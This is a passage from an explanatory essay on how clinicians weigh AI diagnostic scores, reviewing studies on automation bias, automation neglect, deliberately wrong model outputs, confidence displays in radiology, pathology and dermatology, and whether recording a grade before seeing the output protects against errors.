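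The alteration probably made the lower scores less useful than they are when a network makes its own mistakes. If a network scored a melanoma 0.90 for melanoma and 0.01 for a vascular lesion, and the researchers swapped those two numbers, the rater would see a score of only 0.01 for the right answer. A network that mistakes a melanoma for a mole will often still rank melanoma second, where the rater can find it. But a random diagnosis should also be easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible one, and it still misled people who diagnose skin lesions professionally.

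### Probabilities for chest X-rays

The class a person chooses shows their conclusion but not how they reached it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists for their own probabilities, which made it possible to calculate how much weight the radiologists gave to the network's.

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the network's probabilities for 14 findings. Before starting, every radiologist studied 50 example cases with the network's output and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions.

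The researchers used three designs because each had a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. This avoided any effect of memory but gave no direct comparison of one radiologist's readings of the same X-ray.
- 33 radiologists read every one of their 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
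- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the network and then again with it, so nobody could remember the network's output when reading alone.

Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 0.5.

The network was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above those without it. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' unaided ones improved the ranking further. But seeing the network's output did not significantly improve the radiologists' average performance, while seeing the clinical history improved it by 4%.

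When the radiologists could see the network's output, their probabilities were 18.3% closer to it on average. Their assessments improved when the network gave a finding a probability near zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The output also helped when the radiologists had been uncertain themselves and did harm when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

This result counts against the full display. The lower scores matter most when the network is uncertain, as in images A and B, and in such cases radiologists did worse with probabilities than without them. The comparison isn't exact, because each finding had its own probability, with no second-highest grade to consider. But weighing one probability for one finding should be easier than weighing five scores together.

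### Two errors in the weighing

Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem with a formula that allows people to give the wrong weight to each source of evidence. It works with odds: a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. For one finding,

$$\ln(\text{final odds}) = b \,\ln(\text{strength of the network's evidence}) + d \,\ln(\text{own odds})$$

The strength of the network's evidence is the probability of its output when the finding is present, divided by the probability of that output when the finding is absent. The formula gives this evidence a weight of b and the radiologist's own reading a weight of d. Both weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. In the version of the formula that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the network's evidence about a quarter of full weight and their own reading nearly full weight.

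Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 0.20, and the network's output is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 0.69. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 0.34. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the network's output automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

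Radiologists who give the network's output too little weight still move in the right direction, so underweighting alone would not make their performance worse. The researchers therefore needed a second error to explain why the output sometimes did. Radiologists treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how this can move a clinician's estimate in the wrong direction. A finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 0.40, and the network gives 0.30. The network's score also reflects the shadow, so comparing it with the usual 10% can make it look like evidence for the finding when it isn't. If, among patients with such a shadow, the network gives 0.30 half as often when the finding is present as when it is absent, that score is evidence against the finding.

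| How the radiologist uses the 0.30 | Resulting chance of the finding |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.40 |
| Allows for the shared shadow | 0.25 |
| Treats it as independent, with the estimated weights | 0.50 |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 0.72 |

The third row resembles the experiment's result. When the network gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists' average probabilities rose, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. Telling these radiologists to trust the network more would correct the underweighting, but in cases like the one in the last row it would push them further from the right answer.

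The same double counting could occur with grade scores if a speck of dust misled both the clinician and the network.

The skin raters may have improved when the radiologists did not because their network outperformed them by a much larger margin, so switching to its top class helped. They also only had to choose a class, and a rater who gives the network too little weight still chooses correctly if the right class ranks first.

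Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the network alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. If radiologists updated correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the output. This result is a reason not to show probabilities to people who weigh them in this way, but it is equally a reason to find out whether training or a better display would change how they weigh them.

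### A label without a probability

Clinicians would still have to weigh the network's advice if it gave only a label instead of scores. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how 377 American adults used such advice. Participants saw photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave the label "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", with no probability, and participants could revise their estimates.

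Participants who were already nearly certain hardly changed their answers when the label agreed with them. When it contradicted them, they changed their answers more than participants near 50% did. Bayes' rule would usually produce a different pattern. If the label is four times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone who isn't, a participant who starts at 50% should rise by 30 percentage points, to 80%, and one who starts at 5% should rise by only 12, to 17%.

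These patterns persisted when participants were told how the AI was trained and how often it was right. The formula that Agarwal and colleagues used also predicted the average answers less accurately than two alternatives did. The weights estimated for the radiologists may therefore be specific to advice that comes with a probability, though the face experiment tested lay people on an everyday judgement.

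### Knowing how good one's own reading is

To weigh a network's score properly, a clinician needs a fair idea of how reliable they are themselves. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists to see whether this mattered. He measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence when working alone and how often they were right. For a radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 85% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points.

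Across 15 findings, radiologists' average accuracy was 90.09% without the network and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more, since they had more errors to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy also gained more. A typical difference in that gap between radiologists was associated with a difference of about 0.5 percentage points in the gain, about as large as the average improvement.

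The link with confidence is tentative because it depended on how Martin analysed the data. It was statistically significant in the main analysis and when he included only the two designs that compared readings of the same patient. It was not significant when he used a different measure of calibration, or when he analysed readings with and without the clinical history separately. He had not registered the analysis in advance, and he describes the results as associations. They don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using a network.

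If judging one's own accuracy does help, a clinic could support it by giving clinicians regular feedback on their unaided grades.

Experience with an AI may not be enough to teach clinicians when to rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists over five years as they used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. Disagreements with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, but radiologists still differed widely in how often they disagreed with it. Fewer disagreements could mean that they had learned when to rely on the AI, or that they had become less willing to contradict it.

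### A trial that leaves the arithmetic to software

A trial planned at the University of California, San Francisco (NCT07457840) would test whether software can do the weighing better. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, it will recruit 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will read eight written cases of patients with chest pain or breathlessness and give a probability for each of five possible diagnoses, then revise those probabilities after seeing an AI's output.

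Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise* describes two forms the output will take. The ordinary display gives the AI's probability for each diagnosis and the three features of the case that most influenced it. The other starts from the clinician's probability, updates it by Bayes' rule and shows only the change, as in "Your assessment: 45% → Updated assessment: 72%". That example implies evidence about three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Each form will appear both with and without a 95% uncertainty range, making four displays.

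Half of the outputs will be deliberately misleading, so the trial can test whether either change helps clinicians recover from bad advice and whether it improves their overall accuracy.

Automatic updating should correct underweighting, because the software gives the evidence its full weight, but it may not prevent double counting. The clinician bases the first probability on the patient's history, which would normally include pain spreading to the left arm. In the registry's example, that pain is also one of the AI's influential features, so the software will count it twice unless the calculation allows for the overlap. A wrong output could also be harder to spot, because clinicians will see their own probability change without seeing the AI's prediction.

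The uncertainty ranges may seem more useful in the trial than they would be in a clinic. They will extend about 12 to 15 percentage points either side of the estimate for accurate outputs, and the researchers will make them 50% wider for misleading ones. A real model's ranges often don't widen when it is wrong, so they would be a less dependable warning.

No results appear to be available as of early December 2026. The registry record, last updated on 9 March, listed the trial as not yet recruiting, although it gave February 2026 as the start and December 2026 as the expected completion date. UCSF's page also lists it as not yet accepting participants. Even a clear result would not show whether the lower scores help, because the ordinary display gives a probability for each of the five diagnoses and no group will see only the most likely one.

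## Whether the display protects clinicians when the model is wrong

A chart of every grade's score is worth showing if it helps clinicians notice when the network's grade is wrong. Several experiments have given clinicians deliberately wrong outputs, some as a label alone and some with numbers.

### A wrong category on a mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard five-category breast scale. Each mammogram came with one suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

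| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly affected accuracy when the suggestions were correct. The most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong, but they still misjudged over half of those mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to a needless biopsy.

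Wrong suggestions may have caused only part of the 60-percentage-point gap in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists, because right suggestions presumably improved their accuracy. For example, if these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Separating the two effects would require unaided readings of the same mammograms.

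In an RSNA article about the study, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. On a severity scale, that would mean showing the score for every grade. The study did not test this, but clinicians in other studies have seen numbers beside wrong outputs.

### Wrong outputs with numbers attached

Before their experiment on hiding wrong scores, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In a similar task, clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, and a model scored the same three causes separately from 0 to 100.

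Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with the model. In three of the six, one of the scores came from a biased model and the other two came from the standard model. The trial's registry record, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three versions of the bias, and each clinician saw one of them. One version always gave a high score to heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, another to pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

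About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the regions that contributed to any score above 50. Clinicians working alone were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Both changes are averages over all three diagnoses. If the biased model did not change accuracy on the two unbiased diagnoses, it must have lowered accuracy on the biased one by about 34 points.

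The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a gain that could easily be due to chance. They should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

The trial shows that displaying a number for every diagnosis is not enough to protect clinicians from the model's errors. But as in the later experiment, each condition was scored separately, so clinicians had no second-highest score that could make them doubt a wrong one.

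Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of showing a single percentage. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, without images. A language model wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each report came with an estimated risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. In half of the readings, the estimate fit the case. In the other half, the researchers had moved it by 33 to 80 percentage points, enough to put the case in a different risk band.

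| Chose the right next step | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

On malignant cases, the early-stage residents fell from 92% to 48%. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for suitable ones, but many followed them anyway. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, gave wrong estimates a median of 1 and suitable ones 5.

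### Why the results can't rank the displays

It is tempting to compare these falls in accuracy and conclude that numbers soften the harm. Between right and wrong outputs, accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points with a bare category, by 17 points across all residents with a risk estimate, and by about 14 points with a score for each of three diagnoses. But the experiments differed in much more than the display:

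- In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, each assessment was a yes or a no, so someone guessing at random would be right half the time. A scale with several categories leaves far more room to be wrong.
- Only one of their three scores was biased, so two unbiased assessments diluted every misled one.
- The residents could compare the percentage with a written description of the findings. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had to find the abnormality in the image themselves.
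- Wrong advice can be plausible or absurd. A suggestion one category too high is harder to reject than an 80-point error in a risk estimate.

Differences in experience alone could produce gaps as large as those between the studies. Although everyone saw the same display, the residents' results fell by anywhere from about 1 to 32 points. Only a trial comparing the top label alone with the full chart would isolate the display's effect, and that trial is missing.

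### When agreement is not automation bias

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the model may not have followed it. Some images are hard for everyone, so the clinician might have made the same mistake without seeing the model's output.

Wang and colleagues tested their measure of uncertainty on five medical experts. The experts saw images of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance and conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent it. But the experts did not classify the cells before seeing the prediction, so some of the 12 responses may be due to difficult cells rather than over-reliance.

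Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases with and without a model's help, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. Most of this agreement had an explanation other than automation bias.

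| What happened when the prediction was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Wrong alone, and matched the prediction | 81 |
| Right alone, then matched the prediction | 12 |
| Right with the model on screen | 26 |
| Wrong, but in a different way | 1 |

So the model may have changed only 12 of the 93 diagnoses from right to wrong. The pathologists had already misread the other 81 without it. A better display might still have helped with some of those, but it would have had to correct the pathologist's own error as well as the model's.

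In the trial, the pathologists' errors also overlapped with the model's. Pathologists working alone were wrong 16.8% of the time across all cases, but at least 68% of the time on the cases the model got wrong. Treating agreement between a pathologist and the model as two independent opinions would therefore count much of the evidence twice.

In at most 39 readings (12 + 26 + 1), the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was right and the model's prediction was wrong. Pathologists gave up the right diagnosis in 12 of these, or at least 31%. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all 5,264 readings because the model was right in most of the 5,264.

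Some of the 12 readings may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 other readings, and the prediction on the screen was right in at least 19 of those.

Over-reliance also accounted for only a minority of the errors in this trial. With the model's help, pathologists were still wrong in about 8.3% of readings, or roughly 437. The model's prediction was wrong in 94 of those, and in the other 340 or so the right diagnosis was on the screen. A display that made pathologists more sceptical of every prediction could easily have caused more errors than it prevented.

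### Time pressure

When a model is less accurate, clinicians who change their answers to match it can lose more correct answers than they gain. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour cells, about half of the model's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors. The model's help brought the pathology experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the model, they went from right to wrong in 38 readings (about 7%) and from wrong to right in only 29.

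The experts made half of their estimates against a 10-second countdown. These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings each, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and 19 readings per condition are too few for much confidence in it.

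The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the model more when they were rushed. Their average reliance showed a statistically significant increase, from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

The experiment did not include a chart of scores, but its result suggests that time pressure could make one less useful. A clinician with many patients to see and a few seconds per photograph may look only at the tallest bar, in which case the lower scores give no protection when the model is wrong. The countdown is also a crude imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

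### Doubt that readers overlooked

When a network's top-scoring grade is wrong but other grades score nearly as high, clinicians can see from the scores that the answer is uncertain. They may still accept it, and a study of throat biopsies comes closest to testing whether they do so when grading severity.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists grade 115 slides of tissue from the larynx. The four grades, in order of severity, were normal tissue, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and invasive cancer. Each pathologist graded every slide once with a model and once without, at least two weeks apart. With the model, they saw its grade, a heatmap, and a confidence score that was also labelled "high" or "low". The score was the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, so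 a low score meant that the model had given two grades similar probabilities.

Pathologists caught 88.8% of the invasive cancers with the model and 82.7% without it. But in 19 assisted readings, the pathologist and the model both missed a cancer. These readings involved only six slides, and the screen had marked the model's confidence as low on all six. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone.

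The less experienced pathologists made the most serious of these mistakes. They accepted grades as low as "normal" for tissue with invasive cancer, despite the low confidence score. The specialists were also misled, but less dangerously. One accepted "high-grade" for a cancer, and another rejected "low-grade" and chose "high-grade". All the pathologists had received a tutorial and a written guide.

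Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose making low confidence more conspicuous, for example with a pop-up alert. That might work, although clinicians learn to dismiss alerts that appear too often. The confidence score also didn't show which grade had the second-highest score, as a chart of all four grades would have. If the model labels a cancer "low-grade" with low confidence, the second-highest score could be for "normal" or for something worse. A pathologist who saw a tall second bar for "invasive cancer" would have known to look for it.

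The retinal examples show why the gap between the two highest scores can be a poor warning. The chance of referable disease is 0.40 in image A and 0.05 in image B. But the gap is 0.15 in image A and 0.05 in image B, which by this measure makes the network less confident about image B, so a clinician with time to recheck only one photograph would choose B. A display meant to prevent missed referrals should base its warning on the combined score for moderate or worse disease.

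### Confident mistakes

Clinicians cannot tell from any version of the scores when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose the network assigns the label "none" to image A and to image C, a new invented case, although both retinas have moderate disease.

| Grade | Image A | Image C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.960 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Severe | 0.04 | 0.004 |
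| Proliferative | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The chart for image A shows that something may be wrong. The chart for image C looks like the chart for a healthy eye.

If the clinician from the earlier examples reads both photographs as "moderate", combining that reading with the network's scores gives "moderate" a chance of 0.78 in image A but only 0.14 in image C, where "none" has 0.77. A clinician who weighs the evidence perfectly will therefore abandon a correct reading of image C. The chance of moderate disease or worse in image C is still 0.17, above the referral threshold of 1/11, so the patient might still be referred if the clinician acts on that chance rather than on the most likely grade.

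Better calibration would not get rid of such cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network grades 1,000 photographs, giving the top label a score of 0.96 on 900 of them and 0.50 on the other 100. It will be wrong on 36 of the 900 and 50 of the 100, so over 40% of its errors will have a score of 0.96. A clinician who rechecks the 100 low-scoring photographs will find errors in half of them. Finding the other 36 errors would mean rechecking 900 photographs, of which only one in 25 is graded wrongly.

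More sophisticated measures of uncertainty have the same limit, though they may miss fewer errors. When Wang and colleagues tested theirs on retinal scans, 2.0% of the predictions classed as confident were wrong. Selective prediction based on the network's own scores can't help either, because it shows confident mistakes along with confident right answers.

When the network is confidently wrong, showing the full chart may even be worse than showing only the label. A clinician who sees only "none" doesn't know whether the network scored it 0.50 or 0.96, and so has some reason to stay alert. The chart for image C removes that doubt. Showing every score would probably help clinicians resist errors like the one in image A but make errors like the one in image C more persuasive. A trial that averaged over both kinds of error could find no overall effect even if each effect were large.

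The results of an experiment therefore depend heavily on its mix of errors, and researchers have mostly tested errors that clinicians can't detect from the scores. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model always gave the wrong diagnosis a high score. The altered scores in the skin lesion experiment put a random wrong diagnosis first and usually gave the right one little support. These results are strong evidence about trust in a confident model, but much weaker evidence about whether a visible second choice helps. In the planned trial with chest pain cases (NCT07457840), by contrast, misleading outputs will come with wider uncertainty ranges.

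Wang and colleagues' study of blood cells included three wrong predictions with high uncertainty and three with low uncertainty. After responding to each prediction, the experts saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain. This tended to lower their confidence in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for those with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the highlighted parts matched their own doubts about the image. The study had only five experts and three images of each kind, so this is weak evidence at most.

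### Grading before the scores appear

If the display gives no sign that the model is wrong, the main protection left is the clinician's own reading. This is another reason for clinicians to record a grade before they see any output.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled when the advice is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed public data from experiments in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. In one, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged 24 cases, and the advice was wrong in five. In another, 244 people without special training judged works of art in the same way.

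| | Dermatology | Art |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 85.1% | 66.6% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 10.0% | 30.6% |

The dermatology group lost 7.1 points on the cases with wrong advice, even though everyone had committed to an answer first. They gave up about 15% of their right answers, a much smaller share than the art group, but they also accepted right advice only a third as often. Their reluctance to change their answers reduced the harm from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant they missed most of its help.

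Whether the advice helped overall depends on how often participants were initially wrong on the other 19 cases, where the advice was right. The wrong advice reduced each participant's correct answers by an average of about a third of a case (5 × 0.071). At a switching rate of 10%, the right advice made up for that loss if participants had initially been wrong on more than about 19% of the 19 cases. This assumes that right advice never led anyone to drop a right answer.

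No group saw the advice straight away, so these figures can't show how much it helped to answer first. They also can't show that answering first explains the gap between the dermatology and mammography results. Committing to a grade may make people defend it, which would protect wrong answers as well as right ones.

Some more direct evidence comes from outside severity grading. Liu cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing" features, which make people think before they accept advice and can reduce over-reliance. Liu also cites a finding by Nair and colleagues that misleading advice did less harm when people had asked for help than when it arrived unasked. A clinic could combine the two ideas by having clinicians enter a grade and then click to see the scores.

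In medicine, the case that the display protects clinicians still rests mostly on plausible argument. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning and describes "calibrated reliance", in which doctors form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence, and check any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a proposal whose effect on patients nobody has demonstrated. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from wrong advice comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

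Training has not proved a reliable substitute. In one trial in Sánchez's review, erroneous advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people solving logic problems judge their own performance more accurately, but they did no better on the problems where the AI was wrong. Teaching clinicians how accurate they are may therefore not be enough to protect them.

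Giving a first answer before seeing the network's output may protect clinicians least when a good network suddenly gets worse, for example because the clinic has bought a new camera. In an experiment in Liu's data, people chose chess moves before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. For one group, the AI's quality dropped from 80% to 20% partway through. The share of good final moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials and recovered only to 32.8% in the five after that. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop in quality, so they could still find good moves but kept abandoning them for the suggestions of an AI they had come to trust.

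Recording a first grade would at least let a clinic detect this. If clinicians start to override the new camera's results far more often, or to abandon their first grades more often, the clinic will be able to see the change in its records within days. When the clinician and the network disagree about a patient, the software could also send the photograph to a second reader instead of asking the clinician to change the grade. It could do this when the clinician has entered "moderate" and the network scores "none" at 0.96, as in image C.

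The main drawback of grading before seeing the network's output is the time it takes. The clinician has to search the whole photograph unaided, which would use up much of the time that Djoumessi and colleagues' readers saved with boxes around suspicious areas. A clinic could reduce the extra time by having clinicians grade first on only a random sample of photographs, but they would then see the network's answer before judging the rest, including any photographs it misgraded with high confidence.
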